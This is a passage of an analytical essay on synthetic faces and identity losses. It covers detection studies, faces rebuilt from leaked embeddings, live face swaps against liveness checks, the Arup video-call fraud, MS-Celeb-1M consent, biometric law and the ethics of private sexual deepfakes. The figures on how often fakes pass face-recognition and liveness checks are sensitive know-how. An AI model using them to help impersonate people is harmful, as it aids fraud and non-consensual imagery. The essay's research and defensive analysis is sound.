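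Familiarity with a celebrity did not help people detect a synthetic picture shown on its own. The estimated detection rate was 34% among participants who gave the lowest familiarity rating and 29% among those who gave the highest. Over the same range, acceptance of real photographs rose from 59% to 79%. People who knew a face well were apparently more willing to call any picture of it real. Kramer and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes people tolerant of variation because they have already seen the face with many haircuts and expressions. They note that familiarity has helped more in studies of deepfake videos, possibly because a voice and its timing give viewers more to check.

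Labelled comparison photographs helped much more, raising detection from 32% to 56%, though participants also accepted real photographs a little less often (62% of the time instead of 70%). Most of the benefit disappeared in an experiment without the labels, where half the sets of three pictures contained a synthetic one. Participants scored 41%, which is better than choosing randomly among the four possible answers (25%) but worse than always answering "all real" (50%). Anyone who doubts a picture can search for others, but the search results don't come with reliable labels.

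These results probably understate how often such pictures would deceive people in ordinary life. The participants knew that some pictures were fake, and they could not view them on mobile phones, whose small screens hide flaws. But celebrities may be unusually easy to imitate. Kramer and colleagues suspect that the generator does better with very famous people because its training data contains more pictures of them. Their participants also knew the faces from films and photographs, and the person's own sister or colleague might be harder to fool.

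The experiments also provide little evidence about likeness on its own, because the screen named the celebrity and nobody had to work out whom the picture showed. A poor likeness would still have given participants a reason to answer "computer-generated", but those who knew the face best did not use that clue better. Kramer and colleagues did not measure identity scores, and OpenAI has not published details of DALL·E's training data, so the results can't be attributed to an identity loss.

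### Newer tests with human viewers

How often people detect a synthetic face depends heavily on which generator made it. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues tested 524 people on synthetic faces of fictional people from five generators. Before any training, participants who saw one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, and about 89% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024. The two groups of participants scored 75% and 82% on GPT-5 pictures.

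Those scores are far above the 43% in Kramer and colleagues' experiment with fictional people, although both teams took their real photographs from the same collection. The way each team prepared its synthetic pictures may explain much of the difference. Kramer and colleagues matched every synthetic picture to a real photograph and adjusted its colour and sharpness. Guo, Jia and colleagues generated pictures from text prompts and used them unedited, and more than half of the GPT-5 pictures they inspected looked too perfect and idealised.

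Guo, Jia and colleagues found that a short video and five practice questions about the typical faults of GPT-5's pictures raised one group's accuracy from 82% to 94%. A longer general course left the other group at about 75%. Five months later, accuracy had not declined significantly across the study. So people can learn to spot a particular generator's faults, but a victim of impersonation seldom knows which generator to expect.

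Participants aged 18 to 24 did better than older ones. This agrees with *When fakes feel real*, a 2026 study in which people, especially older adults, judged synthetic faces to be more real than photographs. Confidence is no guide to ability. According to *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), an announcement from the Australian National University, most people believe they can spot synthetic faces, but the best generators now make this hard. People may do better with video. In *Is this real?*, another 2026 study, they beat a detection program on deepfake videos but struggled with still pictures.

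None of these studies tested whether a lower identity loss gives a better likeness. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, then tried to predict the order with six networks that shared one design but were trained differently. For randomly chosen, photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3, a network trained to identify people in real photographs predicted the order better than the other five, including an object classifier. However, the object classifier did better on computer-rendered faces seen from varying angles.

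The result for photorealistic faces supports using a face recogniser in the loss. But in Huang, Zhang and Lim's study, ArcFace matched people's judgements no more often than the perceptual measure LPIPS did. The two results may be compatible, because Huang and colleagues compared edited versions of the same face, while Guo, Schütt and colleagues compared different faces. A recogniser could be good at telling whether two people look broadly alike but poor at judging which of two close imitations is better. If so, an identity loss would help most when a generator would otherwise produce a face that looks like someone else, and would do little to make an already recognisable face more deceptive.

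### Why a match carries over to other recognisers

A face-verification system can accept a face without a believable story, even if people wouldn't recognise the face. Conversely, *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes a way to alter photographs so that people still recognise the person but a face-recognition system should not.

A bank is unlikely to use exactly the recogniser that guided a generator's training. A picture trained to match on one recogniser, A, may nevertheless match on another, B. Suppose training changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises A's score fastest. B's score then changes by roughly

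η × ‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖ × cos φ

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the pixels, φ is the angle between them, and η sets the size of the step. If the recognisers rely on unrelated patterns, φ is near 90 degrees and B's score hardly moves. If both respond to the shape of the eyes, a change that brings the eyes closer to the depicted person's raises both scores.

Recognisers seem to rely on some of the same features, as one would expect of networks that learn the same task from similar photographs. In *What makes you, you?*, Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) swapped parts of faces between photographs and tested the results on three recognisers. When they swapped the whole face, all three recognisers usually matched the picture to the person whose face had been inserted. Swapping only the nose or mouth made little difference, but swapping only the eyes cut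 the rate at which the recognisers identified the original person by around 25 to 30%.

Tarollo and colleagues tested whether pictures made using one face-recognition model would also fool others. The pictures looked to them like one person but carried another's embedding. They set each model's threshold at a false match rate of about 1%. When FaceNet guided the training, a separately trained FaceNet accepted 77.6% of the pictures as the hidden person, IR152 accepted 48.3% and MobileFace accepted 40.6%. When ArcFace guided the training, FaceNet accepted 72.2%. Matching is therefore easiest on the design used in training, but other designs also accept many of the pictures. Tarollo and colleagues judged for themselves that a viewer would not notice the second identity, and reported no test with viewers.

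Transfer can fail too, as it did when Jiang and Dong scored Facke with a second recogniser. Researchers who try to remove identity from pictures have a related problem, because one recogniser can fail to identify a face that others still recognise. In *How Private is Private?* (2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues therefore average the results of ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. A verification service could also use several recognisers, but those with similar designs and training photographs would probably make many of the same mistakes.

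### Faces rebuilt from stored embeddings

Many verification systems store embeddings instead of photographs to compare new pictures with. This looks safer because a list of 512 numbers means nothing to a human reader. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) tested how much protection it gives if the embeddings leak.

Han and colleagues used the generator IP-Adapter-FaceID, which expects embeddings from one particular recogniser. They trained a small network to convert other recognisers' embeddings into that form by reducing the squared difference between two embeddings. This training doesn't score any generated pictures, so the matches that follow don't depend on an identity loss in their own training.

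Researchers rebuilt the faces of 1,000 people who had not appeared in the training photographs, making five pictures from each embedding. Four other recognisers then compared the pictures with the people they were meant to show, using thresholds with a false match rate of 1 in 100. For embeddings from the recogniser IRSE50, MobileFace accepted 99.2% of the rebuilt faces, ElasticFace 93.8%, ArcFace 76.1% and GhostFaceNet 65.7%. The average was 83.7%, compared with 7.5% when the researchers gave the generator the embeddings without first converting them.

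Han and colleagues also tested four recognisers that protect privacy by disguising the photograph before processing it. The average match rate was between 83% and 85% for three of them and 67.6% for the fourth, so disguising the photograph evidently did little to protect the embedding. Encoding the embedding itself worked better in some cases. With SlerpFace encoding, ArcFace accepted only 15.4% of the rebuilt faces, but MobileFace accepted 79.4%. With MLP-Hash encoding, ArcFace accepted 71.6%.

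Cloaking the original photographs with the program Fawkes also helped against some recognisers. ArcFace's acceptance rate fell from 76.1% to 27.9%, but MobileFace's was still 97.0%.

A false match rate of 1 in 100 is lenient compared with NIST's requirement of 1 in 10,000, and fewer rebuilt faces would pass at the stricter level. Han and colleagues also did not test the faces on human viewers. Still, people can't replace their faces as they can a leaked password, so a service that stores embeddings should protect them as carefully as it would photographs.

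Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, give match rates at stricter thresholds. Their system is mainly meant to recognise people in portraits that an image generator has altered with heavy make-up or an anime style. Viewers can often still tell who is shown, but face-recognition systems may fail. One use is screening advertisements. Meta has reported comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of public figures. A high identity score can thus work against an impersonator by making a fake celebrity endorsement easier for a platform to find.

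AIFR adds a small network in the middle of a frozen ArcFace. The network learns to correct the altered portrait's features, mainly by reducing

1 − cos(z, 0.3r + 0.7c)

Here z is the corrected embedding, r is the embedding of an ordinary photograph of the person, and c is the normalised average of the embeddings of several such photographs. The formula is that of an identity loss, but it changes how a recogniser represents a picture without changing the picture itself.

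Dai and colleagues then used Arc2Face to generate faces from the corrected embeddings. The table lists each match rate without the correction, then with it. The thresholds correspond to false match rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 on ordinary photographs.

| Original portrait | Recogniser | Threshold, 1 in 1,000 | Match rate | Threshold, 1 in 10,000 | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up | ArcFace | 0.216 | 67% → 89% | 0.303 | 48% → 75% |
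| Make-up | AdaFace | 0.245 | 58% → 82% | 0.357 | 35% → 57% |
| Make-up | MagFace | 0.314 | 58% → 81% | 0.430 | 35% → 56% |
| Anime | ArcFace | 0.196 | 28% → 74% | 0.254 | 10% → 57% |
| Anime | AdaFace | 0.198 | 25% → 73% | 0.256 | 11% → 53% |
| Anime | MagFace | 0.263 | 26% → 72% | 0.328 | 10% → 51% |

ArcFace supplied the embeddings, so its match rates are the least independent. On AdaFace and MagFace, more than half of the faces rebuilt from corrected embeddings still passed the stricter threshold. An anime version of a portrait can hold enough information to rebuild a face that a recogniser accepts, so people who post only that version may wrongly think they have hidden their face. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method to identify or track people without permission.

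The thresholds are also low. For the make-up portraits, ArcFace's threshold was only 0.303 at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, whereas real photographs of the same person averaged 0.677 in the MYSTIQUE test. The two teams used different versions of ArcFace and different photographs, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. A threshold has to be low enough to accept genuine photographs taken years apart or in bad light, so a fake that is only a mediocre match can also pass.

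### Checking for a live person

Passing the match threshold may not be enough to get into an account. Many services also run a liveness check, which looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera. Some of these checks ask the user to turn their head or cover an eye. A video made in advance can't follow an unexpected instruction, but live face-swapping software can copy the movements of the person using it.

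In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested which instructions expose a live face swap. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with a swapped face. The swaps came from two public programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion (running a version of InSwapper). A frozen detector not trained on either program gave each session a suspicion score.

While the volunteers held still, a randomly chosen swapped session had an 87.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. This chance rose to 98.8% when the researchers averaged the scores over a series of random gestures. No single type of gesture was clearly the best. Covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, lowering the chance to 84.0%, compared with 91.0% for holding still. This may be because FaceFusion was running a feature that keeps hands in front of the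 swapped face, but Firc and colleagues did not test it with the feature off.

Swapped sessions were also slower. The median time to complete a gesture was 3.1 seconds for genuine users, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Part of the delay comes from the computer, so faster hardware could reduce it.

The complete system wrongly accepted 2.8% of the swapped sessions and wrongly rejected 11.1% of the genuine ones. The sample was small, so these rates represent only two swapped sessions and four genuine ones. Rejecting one in nine genuine sessions would shut out many honest customers. Firc and colleagues left out sessions that ran out of time, and all six volunteers belonged to the same broad ethnic group. They did not test whether a recogniser would have accepted the swapped faces as the people they depicted, so their results cover only the liveness part of verification.

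An injection check, by contrast, looks for signs that the video comes from software posing as a camera rather than from the device's own camera. The check doesn't depend on whose face appears, so a better likeness doesn't help to get past it. But a service that checks only the face may miss that the whole video feed has been replaced. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected video got past commercial liveness systems, and they point out that the international standard they used to report error rates covers attacks made in front of a camera, not injected video.

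### The video call at Arup

Face-verification checks protect an account only if the fraudster has to pass them. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

CNN reported in February 2024, citing a police briefing, that the fraud began with a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but those doubts faded during the video call because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues. Police said all of them were fake. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

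The likeness was one part of a larger deception. The request seemed to come from a senior manager, its secrecy discouraged the employee from consulting anyone else, and the apparent presence of several colleagues made it look as though others had already agreed. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. If so, an unexpected question or a request to turn sideways might have exposed it. A call to the finance chief on a known number could also have exposed the fraud.

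The public accounts don't identify the software, and they don't include an identity score or a copy of the video that outsiders could test. The fraudsters may have used a face swapper trained with an identity loss, a program trained without one, or real footage with new voices.

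## MS-Celeb-1M and the people whose photographs trained the recognisers

An identity loss also involves people who never appear in the finished picture, because the recogniser that compares a fake with the depicted person learned to do so from photographs of many others. The main version of ArcFace learned from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs that Microsoft published in 2016 without asking the people in it.

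### Ten million pictures from search engines

When Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), large companies had far more face photographs than universities did. They compared Google's private collection of at least 100 million pictures with the largest public one, which had 500,000. They wanted a public test in which a program would recognise any of a million celebrities and link each face to the right entry in Freebase, an online database of facts. To choose the million, they ranked the people in Freebase by how often their names appeared on the web. For the top 100,000, they took about 100 pictures each from search engines, or about 10 million in all. They didn't remove mistakes by hand, and one picture filed under Steve Jobs was a composite of Jobs and Ashton Kutcher, the actor who played him in a film.

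Many of these people were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 90% of the million names appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, so even the top 100,000 must have included a few names that rare. Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, went through the names for *Microsoft Celeb*, a page of his Exposing.ai project. He found 798 journalists, with 69,219 pictures between them, as well as artists, academics and activists. The dataset had 107 pictures of the cryptologist Bruce Schneier and 104 of the filmmaker Laura Poitras. Several people on the list were prominent critics of surveillance.

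Microsoft published the other 900,000 names without pictures, and researchers could use them as search terms. A joint laboratory of the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime used them to collect about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people. Press coverage sometimes failed to distinguish between people whose pictures Microsoft distributed and people it only named. The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a reprint of a 2019 Financial Times report, lists the author Shoshana Zuboff and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill among the people in the dataset. Harvey gives no picture count for either, so Microsoft distributed only their names.

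According to the same report, Microsoft obtained the pictures under Creative Commons licences that allow academic reuse. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants such a licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, learned from the Financial Times that he was in the collection. "I am in no sense a public person," he told the newspaper.

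### The withdrawal in 2019

Microsoft took the collection down in April 2019, days after the Financial Times reported on the companies using it, which included IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and two suppliers of equipment to the authorities in Xinjiang, SenseTime and Megvii. Roberts (2019) noted in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* that Microsoft had until that month boasted of having the largest public collection of its kind. Microsoft said that the research challenge was over and that the employee who ran the site had left, but it did not tell researchers to stop using the pictures.

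People continued to use MS-Celeb-1M. By 10 June, they had downloaded a copy 44 times from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. In October, Imperial College London and InsightFace ran a competition for which they supplied 25 gigabytes of faces cropped from the collection. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the collection.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured the continued use of MS-Celeb-1M by reading a 20% sample of the papers that cited it or something derived from it. They found 54 uses in papers from 2020, which suggests about 270 that year. They also found 20 GitHub repositories still offering models trained on the pictures. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories they had originally identified, 3 passed that condition on and 18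 had licences that allowed commercial use. In an online discussion they quote, a developer said that more or less everyone assumes a dataset's licence doesn't bind the models trained on it, "because it would be extremely inconvenient" otherwise.

### From the photographs to a face swap

The pictures reach a face swapper in several steps. First, other researchers cleaned the collection. Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace on a version with 5.8 million pictures, and a later version has 5.1 million pictures of 93,000 people. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes how the later version was cleaned. An existing ArcFace model discarded pictures that didn't match the others filed under the same name, and so helped to prepare the training data for its successors. Human annotators then removed the remaining errors.

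Training a recogniser on the photographs produces weights, a file of numbers that anyone can copy without the photographs. The developer of a face swapper downloads this file to compute the identity loss, so the generator learns from the recogniser without receiving any photographs from MS-Celeb-1M.

Deleting the photographs does not change a recogniser already trained on them, or the generators that recogniser guided. To undo the photographs' influence, developers would have to retrain the recogniser without them and then retrain all of those generators. Withdrawing the dataset can make it harder to train new recognisers on the same pictures if few copies are in circulation. The owner can also use the withdrawal to tell journals and conferences that they should refuse work based on the data, but this requires giving the reason, which Microsoft didn't do.

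One person's withdrawal would achieve even less. A hundred pictures out of 5.8 million are about 0.002% of the training data, and a recogniser trained without them would probably be almost the same. Only a refusal by very many people would have affected it. Being in the collection also doesn't make someone much easier to fake, since a swapper can use one photograph of anybody. The people in MS-Celeb-1M have a different complaint from the person in a face swap. Microsoft used their faces to build a tool that some of them publicly opposed, though any one of them could have refused with little effect on the result.

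### The collections in use in 2025 and 2026

MS-Celeb-1M was still in use six years after its withdrawal. *MSConv* (2025) describes a new recogniser trained on the 5.1-million-picture version, which it calls "widely used in recent years". UniFace, a library of face-analysis models, offers weights trained on Deng and colleagues' version. According to its documentation, a permissive licence on the software may not extend to the weights.

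Other recognisers now use larger collections, also taken from the web. One collection, Glint360K, combines pictures from MS-Celeb-1M with another celebrity collection, according to *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021). The table draws partly on a list of models in *InsightFace*, a set of user notes on the InsightFace software.

| Recogniser | Training collection | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, main 2018 version | Cleaned MS-Celeb-1M | 5.8 million pictures, 85,000 people |
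| InsightFace's antelopev2 | Glint360K | 17 million pictures, 360,000 people |
| InsightFace's buffalo_l, the source of InSwapper's embeddings | WebFace600K | 12 million pictures, 600,000 people |
| AdaFace, the recogniser in MYSTIQUE's identity loss | WebFace4M or WebFace12M, depending on the version | 4 or 12 million pictures |

Bigger training sets can produce more accurate recognisers, which gives developers a reason to prefer them. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on the IJB-C benchmark, a network trained on Glint360K accepted 97.3% of genuine pairs, against 96.4% for one trained on Deng and colleagues' set. Those figures come from the Glint360K entry on Academic Torrents, which restricts the data and any models trained on it to non-commercial research. InsightFace, however, sells commercial rights to buffalo_l and antelopev2, according to its page *Face Recognition Model Licensing*.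 InsightFace's permission to use the weights doesn't include permission from the people in the photographs.

### Synthetic faces as a substitute

This consent problem might disappear if a recogniser could learn from synthetic faces, which belong to nobody. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) is among the papers arguing that synthetic collections can give reliable recognition without compromising privacy. For *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues trained the same network with the ArcFace loss on a range of real and synthetic collections. The first results column gives the average over five benchmarks of photograph pairs, and the second gives the share of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-C at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

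| Training faces | Average accuracy | Accepted on IJB-C |
|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.28% | 96.67% |
| Arc2Face (synthetic) | 95.99% | 92.66% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 94.74% | 86.66% |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 92.89% | 83.56% |
| DigiFace (computer-rendered) | 79.40% | 41.17% |

A recogniser trained on Arc2Face's generated faces comes close to one trained on the best real collection on the easier benchmarks. On IJB-C, however, it rejected more than twice as many genuine pairs (7.3% against 3.3%). Arc2Face's generator also learned from 42 million real photographs from the web, so the consent problem remains in the generator's own training data. DCFace has the same problem because its generator learned from CASIA-WebFace. Another generator, ID³, trains with an identity loss that penalises mismatched embeddings and needs an existing recogniser to compute. DigiFace avoids most of these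 problems by drawing faces with computer graphics, but its accuracy is far lower.

Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, reported the first synthetic collection to train recognisers to a higher average accuracy than CASIA-WebFace, 94.93% against 94.79%. The synthetic collection had 12 million pictures, while CASIA-WebFace has about half a million. With 10,000 synthetic people, roughly as many as the real people in CASIA-WebFace, the average was 93.89%. Recognisers trained on synthetic people also had larger gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. Only one of the 11 synthetic collections they tested produced a recogniser that could tell identical twins apart better than by guessing. They attribute this to how such collections define a new person, as an embedding sufficiently unlike all the others, which leaves no pairs as alike as twins for the recogniser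 to train on.

Synthetic faces can correctly rank recognisers by accuracy, but they produce different scores from real faces (*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, 2026). A match threshold chosen using synthetic faces may therefore give a higher false match rate at a real border gate than its designers intended.

An identity loss doesn't need a threshold, and it might work well enough with a slightly less accurate recogniser. Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a recogniser will work in the loss, since Kim and colleagues' recogniser and ArcFace were about equally accurate but had very different effects when used to train generators. Neither Vidal and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues used their recognisers in an identity loss, so their work doesn't show whether those recognisers would be good enough.

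A more direct remedy would be to pay people for their photographs. None of the collections that Vidal and colleagues compared came with permission obtained this way, so their figures can't show how much accuracy would be lost by requiring it. Paying 100,000 people $20 each would cost $2 million before recruitment expenses, which is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for Microsoft.

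### Embeddings under European law

The law might also protect people when somebody computes an embedding of their face. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. A photograph doesn't count as biometric data until somebody processes it by technical means that make such identification possible. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with exceptions that include explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

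Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, told the Financial Times that Microsoft's lawyers were probably worried about Article 9 when the company withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. He doubted that the people in the dataset had clearly made their faces public in the legal sense.

It is less clear whether Article 9 covers an embedding used only in a loss. On the broad reading it does, because the embedding is the same list of numbers that a bank would store to verify a customer, and the faces Han and colleagues rebuilt show how much information about a person it contains. The loss also makes the same comparison as a verification system, but without the threshold. The regulation doesn't require data to be kept for a minimum time before it applies.

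On the narrow reading, the purpose is decisive, and nobody training a generator is trying to identify the person in a picture. The program computes two embeddings, uses them to calculate a penalty and discards them a moment later, often without a name attached to either. The embedding may therefore meet the definition in Article 4 but fall outside the prohibition in Article 9, although the developer would need some other legal basis for using personal data.

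The narrow reading is more convincing for a training loss than for a generator that takes the embedding as an input. PuLID's user picks one person, and the program computes that person's embedding in order to reproduce their face. But the user already knows who the person is, so "identifying" may not be the right word for what the program does. With Xu and colleagues' swapper, the depicted person may never have an ArcFace embedding at all, because the program uses ArcFace only in training. A rule about recognisers' embeddings could then protect the people in the training pictures but not the person shown in the fake, unless it also covered the features that the swapper's own encoder extracts.

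### The Illinois act and the Lensa suits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has no general purpose test like the one in Article 9. It covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" and any information based on such a scan that is used to identify somebody, but not photographs. Before obtaining either kind of data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. People can sue for damages if it doesn't. The federal appeal ruling in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (August 2026), available on FindLaw, sets out these duties.

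Courts have read the definition both ways. In a case against Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of online pictures, a court held that the exemption for photographs doesn't cover face geometry extracted from them (Inside Class Actions, *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview*, 2022). That supports the broad reading, though Clearview did use its data to identify people.

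Other judges have been stricter. *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, 2024) describes the dismissal of a suit over X's filter for pornographic pictures, which neither recognised faces nor recorded distinct facial measurements. A recogniser's embedding is harder to defend on that ground. But Mealey's reported that in July 2024 a judge also found the allegations about Samsung's photo app insufficient, although the app groups pictures by face. Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another judge dismissed a suit over a photo-sharing service for university events for a similar reason.

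The appeal court upheld the Samsung dismissal without deciding whether the app's face templates were biometric data. It held that Samsung didn't control the templates, because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that they ever left users' devices. If other courts follow this, a company that computes embeddings on its own servers, for training or customers, is more exposed to liability than one that publishes a generator for people to run on their own devices.

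In February 2023, users sued Prisma Labs under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) over Lensa, an image generator that makes stylised avatars from a user's selfies. They alleged that Prisma had taken their facial geometry from the selfies without the required notice and release and, according to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, had trained its model on the data. Prisma called the claims baseless. In August 2023, a Californian federal court sent the case to private arbitration because the users had accepted terms that required it, as Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023) explains. The court therefore did not rule on whether Lensa had collected biometric data.

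Tyrone Brantley, the plaintiff in a second suit, had never used Lensa, so he had not accepted its terms. He argued that his social-media pictures must be in LAION-5B, a list of over five billion captioned online pictures. Stability AI had used LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, the model that Lensa used to make its avatars. In *Brantley v. Prisma Labs*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed the suit in 2024. It found that he had given no good reason to believe that his pictures were in LAION-5B or that Prisma had used them, and noted that the public could search the collection. It also held that it had no jurisdiction over Prisma. The outcome of neither suit depended on an identity loss.

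Somebody in MS-Celeb-1M could get past the first obstacle more easily because lists of the names are public, but that may not be enough. Two people accused IBM of taking templates of their faces for a training collection called Diversity in Faces, and sued Google for obtaining the collection. A judge dismissed most of their case, according to Biometric Update's *Plaintiffs failed to prove Google violated BIPA*.

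## A convincing fake that nobody else sees: what consent protects

Suppose a man uses an image generator to turn a photograph that a colleague posted online into a realistic sexual picture of her, looks at it alone and deletes it. She never finds out, nobody mistakes the picture for a real one, and her reputation doesn't suffer. Many people would still say he has wronged her. If he had only imagined the same scene, most of them would probably call it his own business.

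The philosopher Carl Öhman named this puzzle the "pervert's dilemma" in 2020. In his version, which Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, takes up, the woman can never learn of the picture and it can never reach anybody else. Each of these claims then looks plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. Making a pornographic fake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about her without her consent is normally permissible.
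3. If the picture can never get out, no morally relevant difference separates the two.

In ordinary life the third claim is false. A picture can survive in a backup, a thief can steal the phone, and an online generator may keep its own copy, whereas a fantasy can't leak. The man exposes his colleague to a risk of humiliation she never agreed to, and deleting the file afterwards doesn't change that. This is a good reason not to make the picture, but it would be a weak one if he worked offline on a secure computer. Öhman stipulates that there is no such risk in order to find out whether anything else is wrong.

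### One picture and the practice it belongs to

Öhman answers that the two acts are alike in isolation but differ as social practices. *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (Benn, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and 99% of those put women's faces on performers' bodies. Öhman thinks this practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video does so. He thinks sexual fantasy in general plays no comparable role, although a particular fantasy may have objectionable content.

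Kirkpatrick objects that a sexual fake of a rich, white, heterosexual Western man would seem to wrong him too. Gender inequality can make such pictures worse for women without being the only reason the pictures are wrong. A picture that one man sees and deletes adds almost nothing to the practice, and Öhman accepts that removing any one video would leave the practice just as harmful. Öhman's argument gives society a reason to oppose these pictures, but it doesn't show how this man has wronged this colleague.

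### Control over one's own appearance

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) asks three things about a fake: whether the depicted person would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The first matters most to her, and she bases it on Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means.

To explain why a picture of someone's face is so serious, De Ruiter adds to that principle an idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people don't just have bodies but are their bodies. Other people know us mainly by our faces and voices, so a realistic fake interferes with how a person's identity takes shape among them. One woman who found herself in a sexual deepfake described desperately wanting to say, "That's not me!" De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation. It forbids others to manipulate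 a person's face or voice in highly realistic footage to which that person would object, but it doesn't let people dictate every portrayal of themselves.

The hidden picture is a hard case for this view. De Ruiter holds that a sexual fake wrongs a woman even if she is the only person who sees it, but here she doesn't see it either. Kirkpatrick argues that nobody has interfered with her social identity if the picture never circulates. The Kantian part of the argument applies even without an audience, because the man has used her likeness against her probable wishes. But she might object just as strongly to his fantasy, so it's hard to distinguish the picture from the fantasy on these grounds.

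*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes three harms to the person depicted. The first, virtual domination, is a form of objectification: a maker turns a particular woman into a digital toy that does whatever he wants. Rini and Cohen point to forum users who casually ordered videos, specifying the actress and the sex act. The performers whose bodies appeared in those videos had not agreed either.

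Rini and Cohen call the second kind of harm illocutionary, which means forcing someone into a speech act that she doesn't want to perform. In a legend that they consider almost certainly untrue, Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, just to make him deny it. They imagine the same trick with a fake video of a politician. Most viewers know that it is fake, but the jokes and questions continue until the politician calls a press conference to deny it. Even if everyone believes the denial, the fake has harmed the politician as a speaker by forcing the denial.

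The third harm affects the victim's memory. In one experiment that Rini and Cohen cite, people who saw doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen fear that a stream of slightly altered videos could make someone distrust her memory altogether, which they call panoptic gaslighting. They admit that this is the most speculative of the three harms.

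A picture that nobody else sees can't force the colleague to speak or make her doubt her memory, which leaves domination as the possible wrong. The man has made her likeness do what he wants, but he could also do that in his imagination. Treating the picture differently from a fantasy requires explaining why it matters that the picture exists outside his head.

The philosophers Story and Jenkins (2023) doubt that making a private fake is inherently wrong. They argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in shaping their own relations with others. Deliberately spreading a false depiction violates this right. Realistic fakes are especially troubling because viewers find them hard to doubt, and the impression may persist after a correction. Story and Jenkins find making a picture for oneself worrying, but they think it involves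 no such tampering. They would therefore reject the first claim in Öhman's puzzle for a picture that stays private.

Kirkpatrick tests this view with the case of a pornographic actor. Someone hires a body double to re-enact one of the actor's published scenes frame by frame, then adds the actor's face and distributes the result. The video shows nothing false about what the actor has done, yet it still seems to wrong him. Story and Jenkins could reply that the video is still false because it passes for a recording of the actor, but that reply is weaker if the video is clearly labelled as fake.

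### Making the picture without permission

Benn argues that the wrong begins when somebody makes the picture. Consent to sex is not consent to being recorded, as hidden cameras in holiday flats show, so making a sexual image needs separate consent. A fake can be an image of someone either because she is identifiable in it or because it derives from a photograph of her. Benn calls the second a material connection, and it can hold even when nobody can recognise her. A blurred photograph of a woman from the neck down is still a photograph of her. Since photographers have always retouched their work, editing a photograph doesn't remove the need for consent, and adding sexual content creates a new need for it.

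This view explains the difference between the picture and the fantasy, because only the picture is made from her photograph. Another objection is that a hidden camera may need permission because it records something private, while a fake reveals nothing about the colleague's body or sex life. Benn replies that even a loss of privacy is wrong only when it happens without consent. But consent may matter there because there is something private to protect. If so, the argument doesn't apply to a fake without a further reason.

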